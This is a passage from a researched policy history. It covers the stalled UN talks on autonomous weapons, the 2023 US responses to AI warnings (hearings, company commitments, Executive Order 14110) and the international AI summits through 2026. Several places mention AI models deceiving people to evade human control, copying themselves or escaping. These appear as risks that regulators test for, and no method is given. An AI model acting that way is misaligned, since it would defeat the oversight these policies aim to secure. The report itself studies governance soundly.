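The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* observes that this clearly mattered to the governments that chose the CCW as the forum. A military power could agree to talks knowing that other states could not outvote it. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

CCW members can reach consensus, as they did when they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, but few armed forces had much use for those weapons. Autonomous weapons could give their owners faster reactions and fewer casualties, and the main powers fear falling behind one another. In April 2018, US Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told senators that American forces had to regain their edge, partly through research into autonomous systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer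 Robots’*. Later that year, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked progress towards a treaty, according to *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018).

Russia and the United States publicly argue that the existing law of war is sufficient, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones do. Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume that a person weighs each attack. The disagreement is partly about whether software can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and partly about whether a machine should make that decision even if it can.

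Negotiators have struggled throughout to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that weapons with simple autonomous functions, such as mines, have existed for decades, so a broad definition would cover equipment that armies already own. A narrow definition, however, may cover nothing. In 2018, China proposed one limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off after launch. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would hardly restrict them.

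In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian negotiators had first weakened it by forcing out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports from a *Washington Post* investigation. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds that they removed the demand that the systems work predictably and reliably. The two delegations brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up with some 15 hours of amendments. No cameras or campaigners were in the room, so news coverage could put little pressure on the negotiators while they settled the wording.

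States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW failed to ban them. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) raised this option before that year's conference. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable even to states outside it, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them.

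### The case for and against "killer robots"

The phrase "killer robot" gave a name to a dry subject that would have made few front pages as "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and wire services were still using it in headlines in August 2026. Campaigners benefited directly from the phrase, because much of the coverage of the July letter cited them. Support for new rules also grew. About 30 states were urging a ban by 2019, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*, and by November 2026 the campaign counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The later count uses a broader category, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth. The use of armed drones in several wars also probably persuaded more governments than any headline did.

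Critics think the phrase made a technical subject look like fiction. A trace of this concern appears in the 2019 guiding principles, one of which warns against treating the technology as if it were human. The image of a distant, humanlike machine also suited governments that wanted to wait. In 2017, Russia called the lack of working examples the main problem in the discussion. The image also draws attention away from software that recommends targets to a human officer. According to the *Washington Post*'s investigation, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of its 2026 war with Iran. That system falls outside the July letter's definition if a person approves each strike, even if the person has only seconds to check. The deleted requirement for human review would have addressed this case.

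Catastrophe framing probably did more good than harm at the start, when the problem was getting diplomats to meet at all. It does not explain the later deadlock well, because the American and Russian negotiators who removed safeguards line by line in 2026 were clearly taking the subject seriously.

### The four checks

The July 2015 letter cannot explain why the talks began, because states had agreed to them in 2013. The campaign that began that year is a more plausible cause, but Heyns's report appeared at about the same time, and their effects are hard to separate. At most, the letter and its coverage helped to turn informal meetings into an expert group and to keep the subject under discussion.

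In September 2018, the European Parliament cited both the 2015 letter and the 2017 letter from company founders in the preamble to a resolution calling for a binding treaty. The resolution itself was not binding, and supporters of a treaty still had to persuade the American and Russian governments.

A treaty requiring meaningful human control would address the danger the signatories described. The guiding principles address it poorly, since a government could follow them and still mass-produce the quadcopters described in the letter. Neither would do much about frontier AI outside the armed forces, which was Musk's concern in 2017.

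The record is better on the fourth check, at least for the process. The expert group kept meeting after the 2015 headlines faded and through several changes of government. It counts as a new body, the second step on the outcome scale. The guiding principles come close to the third step, a voluntary commitment, but mostly restate duties that states already had. Without the catastrophe frame, the talks would probably still have opened in 2014, and Russia would still have had its veto in 2026.

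## Washington in 2023: open letters, Senate hearings and an executive order

In March 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months, but no company did. By the end of October, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest models to the government. Congress held hearings but passed no law. The order was the only binding federal rule on frontier AI to come out of 2023, and President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025.

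### Four warnings in ten weeks

The public was already paying attention to AI. More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January 2023, two months after its release, according to Murray (2023). In February, a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, says AI labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems nobody can understand or reliably control. It mentions propaganda and job losses as well as the possibility that machines could replace humanity. It mainly asks for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if the companies don't agree quickly. It also calls for longer-term measures, including a new regulator, tracking of highly capable systems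 and large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

Most coverage of the open letter began a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day Bengio, Mila's founder and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, co-signed. News reports tended to lead with the letter's call for a pause and Elon Musk's signature, and gave much less space to the regulations it proposed.

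Also on 29 March, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about AI risk for two decades and thought the letter asked for too little. He expected that superhuman AI would kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it under the conditions of the time. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that violated it. People in the room laughed the next day when a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction.

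Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, announced his departure from Google on 1 May. He said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers, including false information, lost jobs and machines more intelligent than people. He didn't ask for a particular law. Reporters called him the "godfather of AI", and his resignation gave them an eminent insider who had little to gain from the warning.

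The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It named no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it, and officials could decide what it required. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up survey, 36 percent of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, and 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some opponents therefore objected to the comparison with nuclear war and might still have supported a law on AI safety.

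### The May hearing

Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. The transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), shows that senators spent most of the nearly three hours on present harms. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, opened with a software-generated imitation of his own voice. Others asked about false election information, songwriters' royalties, local newspapers and children. They usually compared AI to social media, which several said Congress had failed to regulate in time.

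Extinction came up briefly at the hearing. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Pressed on this, Altman said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". That phrase became one of the hearing's best-known lines, although Altman never mentioned extinction. In July, Bengio misquoted it to the same subcommittee as "terribly wrong".

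John Kennedy, a Republican, made the most explicit reference to extinction. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. He later told Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, though he would have preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

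Near the end of the hearing, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed the risks he had heard about. He named lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinions and damage to elections, but not loss of control. He then raised the pause letter, describing it as a call by about 1,000 people for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him on the number and the request. Hawley remembered the famous names and the pause, which suggests that much of the letter's content did not reach the Senate.

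None of the three witnesses defended a six-month halt. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and preferred audits and safety standards, while Marcus said he had signed the open letter to draw attention to the problem. Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal, a fellow Democrat, warned that America's adversaries would not wait.

News coverage mostly focused on the companies' request for regulation, which had surprised senators. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) led with that request, and CNN (2023) also reported Altman's view that AI would eliminate some jobs and create better ones. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, put election integrity and company liability in its headline. The hearing is therefore weak evidence that the spring's catastrophe coverage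 had changed senators' view of the problem.

### July's promises and a change of tone

On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023) described them as meant to ensure products were safe before release. According to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), they included testing models' security before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity. The companies also agreed to develop watermarks and to study bias and privacy. The commitments to test for biological and cyber risks and to protect models from theft bore directly on catastrophe. No official could punish a company that skipped a test or released a model that failed one.

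Four days later, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and Stuart Russell. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* volume (2024), Blumenthal says that people in Connecticut and around the country kept calling AI "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He speaks of dangers up to "potentially even human extinction" and adds that many experts besides the three witnesses had raised the risk of extinction. He also calls the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

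In May, Blumenthal had turned a quotation about the end of humanity into a question about jobs. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* notes that a surprising amount of the July session concerned existential risk. This contrast is the best evidence from these hearings that the warnings reached a legislator. The evidence is limited because Blumenthal chose the July witnesses, and two of them were among the best-known scientists who feared losing control of AI.

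The witnesses also described more specific dangers and proposed more specific remedies than most open letters do. Amodei said that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably, and he expected that they might fill in all of them in two or three years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release, tighter control of advanced chips and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Bengio asked for licences, research on defences against rogue AI, and limits on publishing powerful models that anyone could modify. Russell asked for a kill switch that operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and for the power to recall models that break the rules.

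Even so, the first question after their opening statements was about the 2024 election. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, also put election security first. Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. The Future of Life Institute adapted to this audience. Its statement on the hearing, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), mentions discrimination and disinformation before catastrophic and existential risks.

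### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with the risks of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, reduced competition and threats to national security. One of its eight guiding principles concerns safety and security, and the other seven cover innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

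The order addresses catastrophic risk in its definitions and in section 4. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The pause letter and Yudkowsky had also raised the concern about losing human control.

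Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run of whether the model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

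A model fell under the interim rule if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule probably covered no model then on the market. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

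Other provisions required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. Another covered the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. These measures fit the dangers Amodei had described in July much better than the commitments did.

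The reporting requirement in section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no authority to stop a model's release, even if the company disclosed that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The order therefore met only half of the minimum test for serious governance, since officials could learn about a dangerous model but not demand changes to it.

### Why the president acted and Congress did not

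By May 2023, ChatGPT had made AI visible, and eminent scientists were saying it might be dangerous. In Kingdon's terms, AI was now established in the problem stream. The White House and Congress differed in the other two streams, policy and politics.

The administration already had proposals to work with. It had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, NIST had released a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gave the president authority to demand information from companies. Biden needed no votes to use any of these. The July commitments took only the consent of seven companies, several of which were publicly asking for regulation. (Critics suspected them of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals.)

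Members of Congress made many proposals but did not agree on one. In the May hearing, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power plants. Hawley thought companies would capture such an agency and preferred to let people sue. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast tool. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed both a new agency and licences for the technology in general, and wanted rules only for particular uses. As Kingdon's model predicts, several senators took the opportunity to promote bills they had written to deal with social media, including Peter Welch, who had proposed a digital regulator the previous year.

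Blumenthal and Hawley tried to combine their ideas in a one-page outline for a law, published on 8 September. The law would have had an independent body license advanced general-purpose models, let people sue over harm, and protected children and consumers. Of the Senate proposals, this one best matched the warnings, but it never became law.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, separately held a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Two Senate subcommittees held AI hearings on 12 September, the day before the first forum (Miller, 2023, *Transcript: US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.*). At that forum, Schumer asked the technology executives and campaigners whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, but the question was too broad to settle anything. The ninth and last forum took place in December, on the same day as another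 forum about "doomsday scenarios".

In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. On catastrophic risk, it encouraged Senate committees to work out when a model should need testing before release. The committees had already been discussing that question for a year, and the roadmap gave them no bill to vote on.

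Passing a bill was also politically harder than the friendly hearings suggested. It needed the support of the Republican-controlled House, which had no speaker for most of October 2023, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Hawley said in July that there was a lot of talk about regulating technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, warned at the same hearing that delay could lead to partisanship and inaction. Warnings of AI catastrophe helped to open an agenda window in 2023, but no decision window followed in Congress.

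### Whether ChatGPT alone would have been enough

A sceptic could say that the warnings changed nothing, because ChatGPT would have led to the same hearings and the NIST framework would have led to the same executive order. This is probably true of the May hearing. Hawley said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached public consciousness. Another Senate committee was holding a hearing on government use of AI that same morning.

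Much of the order also draws on earlier work. Its civil rights section lists the Blueprint and the NIST framework, but not the letters or the extinction statement, as steps to build on. Another section requires a companion to the framework for generative AI. EPIC likewise placed the July commitments in a sequence with the NIST framework and a White House announcement in May. Concern about catastrophe was not entirely new to federal documents either, since the voluntary NIST framework already advised developers to stop work on a system that presented catastrophic risks.

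The reporting rule is harder to derive from that earlier work, because the framework set no computing threshold and did not require companies to report anything. The pause letter had asked for tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power. Altman had suggested a threshold based on computing power and tests for self-replication, and Amodei had described biological dangers. These elements all appear in section 4.2 of the order or in its definitions. The Future of Life Institute had also acted as a policy entrepreneur would, publishing detailed recommendations within three weeks of the letter and submitting a memorandum for the record of the May hearing.

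That resemblance shows that people who feared catastrophe influenced the order, but not that news coverage gave them that influence. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed government officials on its biological research and that all of them "found the results disquieting". Officials could have written the reporting rule after those briefings even if no newspaper had mentioned extinction. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, suggested another influence when he said that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

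If the news had framed AI more calmly, but the models, lobbying and volume of coverage had been the same, Biden would very likely still have signed an order on AI in 2023, with similar sections on bias, workers and privacy. The reporting rule might have been weaker or absent. Coverage of the warnings made it easier for officials to treat self-replicating software as a subject for regulation, and the change from laughter in the press room in March to the text of the October order is some evidence of that. But officials also received private briefings, so it is impossible to say how much the news contributed.

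### How far each response went

The table applies the outcome scale and the four checks to each response.

| Response | Step reached | Under way before the warnings? | Did officials cite the warnings? | Does it fit catastrophic risk? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearings | 1: talk | Interest was, because of ChatGPT | Briefly in May, at length in July | Witnesses' proposals did | Led to no law |
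| Company commitments | 3: voluntary commitment | Partly, through NIST's framework | Only in general terms | Partly: tests, but no power to block a release | No penalty for abandoning them |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | 1: talk | No | Blumenthal did in the July hearing | Yes, through licensing | Never became law |
| Insight Forums and roadmap | 1: talk | No | One forum was on "doomsday scenarios" | Weakly | Ended with recommendations |
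| Executive Order 14110 | 4: binding rule | Much of the material on present harms was | Not by name | Partly: reports, but no power to block a release | Revoked after less than 15 months |

The order only just reaches the fourth step, because most of it instructed federal agencies and its main binding requirement for developers was reporting. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when the administration changed.

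Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*) and three days later signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), invokes that second order in support of American dominance. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That complaint fits the provisions on equity and civil rights better than those on biological weapons, which suggests that the revocation was not simply a backlash against warnings of catastrophe. Combining both kinds of risk in one document had won the order wide support in 2023, but it also allowed opponents of one part to remove the other.

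Some of the ideas returned in June 2026, when Trump signed an order that gave the government limited early access to advanced models from companies that volunteer. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given officials 90 days to assess a model. The final version shortened that period and explicitly prohibited licensing, which Altman had asked the Senate to consider in 2023.

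## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter was making news, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new law on AI. Ten weeks later, it announced the first major global summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park. Catastrophe has featured less in the official language of the three summits since then. The testing institute that Britain founded in 2023 has outlasted two prime ministers, but it still depends on companies' goodwill because Parliament has not passed the binding law that the Labour Party promised in 2024.

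### How the British government came to hold a summit

The white paper left AI to existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the research organisation GovAI, describes a light-touch policy that regulated how AI was used rather than the underlying technology. It also dates British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind was making impressive progress, long before the open letters.

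On 13 April, the *Financial Times* published an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth warning of a race towards "God-like AI". On 24 April, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A month later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The extinction statement came out on 30 May. On 7 June, the government announced the summit, and later that month it appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce.

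According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time of the announcement, which came shortly after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement. But the taskforce and the meeting with the companies came before the statement, so the statement can have influenced only the announcement.

Matt Clifford, the investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave MPs another explanation a week after it ended. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), records him saying that existing systems had surprised their creators, that companies were about to release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He did not mention the letters. Officials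 gave a similar account in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, acknowledged that the emphasis had shifted to safety after the white paper, and an official credited the AI Council, a panel of outside experts, with helping to bring about the taskforce. Ministers like to say they acted on expert advice, so the fact that they did not mention the headlines is weak evidence that the headlines had no effect.

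Sunak himself was more outspoken in a speech on 26 October. He quoted the extinction statement and warned that AI could help terrorists build chemical and biological weapons. PoliticsHome reported that he also described a worst case in which people lose all control of the technology, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. By then the prime minister was generating coverage of AI catastrophe as well as responding to it. The encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023* lists an *Independent* story headlined "Extinction risk from AI on same scale as nuclear war, Sunak warns".

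### Bletchley Park

| Summit | Official name | Stated agenda | What participants signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Safe development of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Nobody, but the testing agreement did not include China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU; ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU; safety commitments: 16 companies | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
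| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, including China | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, planet and progress" | Declaration: more than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No major AI power |

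The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the first summit aimed to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Two weeks beforehand, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was pressing other countries to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023). They did so in the summit's declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

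Not everyone liked the emphasis. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, called in a London speech for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, Quartz reported. Before the summit, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, had asked whether Britain could lead on a global position when it had not settled its own. Its later assessment, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, was much more favourable.

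Clifford told the MPs that in the summer, officials would probably have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They also got nine leading developers of language models to agree to let the governments of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said the state should be involved because companies lack secret knowledge about cyber and biological threats, and because competition would tempt them to cut their own tests short. Britain did not invite China to this session. Clifford said that there had been no disagreement, that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that the two sides had no security cooperation on which to base such intrusive tests.

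The promise had no legal force, and Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that details were light. Sunak did not want a law yet. Heale reported that he asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

### What companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. In a statement to Parliament, a British minister said it "built on the legacy" of Bletchley. The agenda added innovation and inclusivity to safety, but the meeting also produced the most demanding text of the series.

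Sixteen companies, including one from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below that level. If it could not, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. This was close to a rule for when to stop, except that each company chose its own limit and judged whether it had reached it.

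By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of the 12 frameworks was a draft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all published, so most of the leading Western developers kept that part of the promise.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies followed their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had honoured the commitments, and no outside body had the authority to decide who was right. The earlier promise to let governments test models has also proved fragile. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges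 AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

France chose the word "Action" for its summit while Joe Biden was still president, so the new name was not a response to Donald Trump's return. President Macron wanted to attract investors, and on the eve of the summit he announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. News coverage concentrated on his speech and on the two refusals to sign.

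The two governments gave different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. Critics suspected that Britain did not want to displease Washington. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted more attention to the dangers, called the summit a missed opportunity.

The British government had already changed how it talked about AI. The New Statesman (2026) describes a cabinet meeting at which Keir Starmer, Labour's prime minister from July 2024, told colleagues to be optimistic about AI. In 2025, his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called it "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Starmer had been talking to Clifford, who had also advised Sunak, and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had attended Sunak's meeting in May 2023. Since the same two men advised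 both prime ministers, the tone probably changed more because Labour wanted economic growth than because experts gave new advice about the danger.

Three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech. The institute went on testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether people could lose control of them, although Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, took the new name as a retreat from safety. In November 2023, Clifford had told MPs that he regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk, so excluding it narrowed the institute's work towards catastrophe, even as ministers talked about catastrophe less.

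In New Delhi, "Impact" mainly meant what AI could do for people in developing countries. Much of the news coverage was about investment pledges, overcrowding, and a university that had presented a Chinese robot dog as its own. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the final declaration, which was easy to do because its commitments were modest and voluntary.

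### The institutes and the scientific report

Camrose told the Lords committee that the British institute would receive about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, £400 million in total. A separate government team was responsible for tracking every kind of AI risk, including those from ordinary systems already in use. When a committee member asked for that team's budget, the official responsible did not know it. The comparison gives some support to people who complained that work on catastrophe was taking money from work on present harms, although most of the institute's money went on specialist staff and computing power, which the other team may not have needed. The committee later concluded that the government had focused too narrowly on high-end safety risks. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, disagreed when she appeared before it, in evidence published by UK Parliament.

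The US AI Safety Institute began within the standards agency NIST in the same week as the Bletchley summit. In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he told it to keep testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

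Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute. Clifford said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, had inspired the idea. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, a full one before Paris and a second full one before New Delhi. The report recommends no policies, which may be one reason it has survived disagreements among the governments that back it.

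### The missing British bill and the next summits

In February 2024, Sunak's government accepted that developers of highly capable models would eventually need binding rules but did not commit to a law, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Labour went further in its manifesto that year, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

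No bill followed, and in November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of one (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Two months later, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) suspected a "Washington effect", apparently meaning a reluctance to get out of step with Trump. The privacy association IAPP (2026) reported that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported that the speech did include a bill on regulatory "sandboxes", which would relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products.

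Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and at first showed little interest in the subject. Ball found in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that Burnham had spread responsibility for technology across departments. In September, the government refused to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was "exploring" narrower action, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

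Official language changed again that autumn. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from companies and their employees and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill already in progress to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. This protection would not give officials any control over the developers of those systems.

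On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access, require incident reports or halt a release.

Twelve days later, Burnham published a letter from the institute. It said, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his response: a cabinet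 committee on AI, £500 million for testing and cyber defences, and a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes the G20 will agree in 2027. The compact would include independent checks on developers. He still did not promise a law on frontier AI, as Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, before the G20 leaders meet in Manchester in November. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss want to emphasise practical governance and participation by all countries, including developing ones. The planned theme is "human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive" AI, according to ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss government announced these plans before the September warnings and may revise them.

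### Did the alarm build anything that lasted?

The summits can be read in two ways. One is that alarm about AI in 2023 led to institutions that lasted after the alarm faded. The other is that a summit based on alarm had no support once governments wanted growth and feared losing a race with China.

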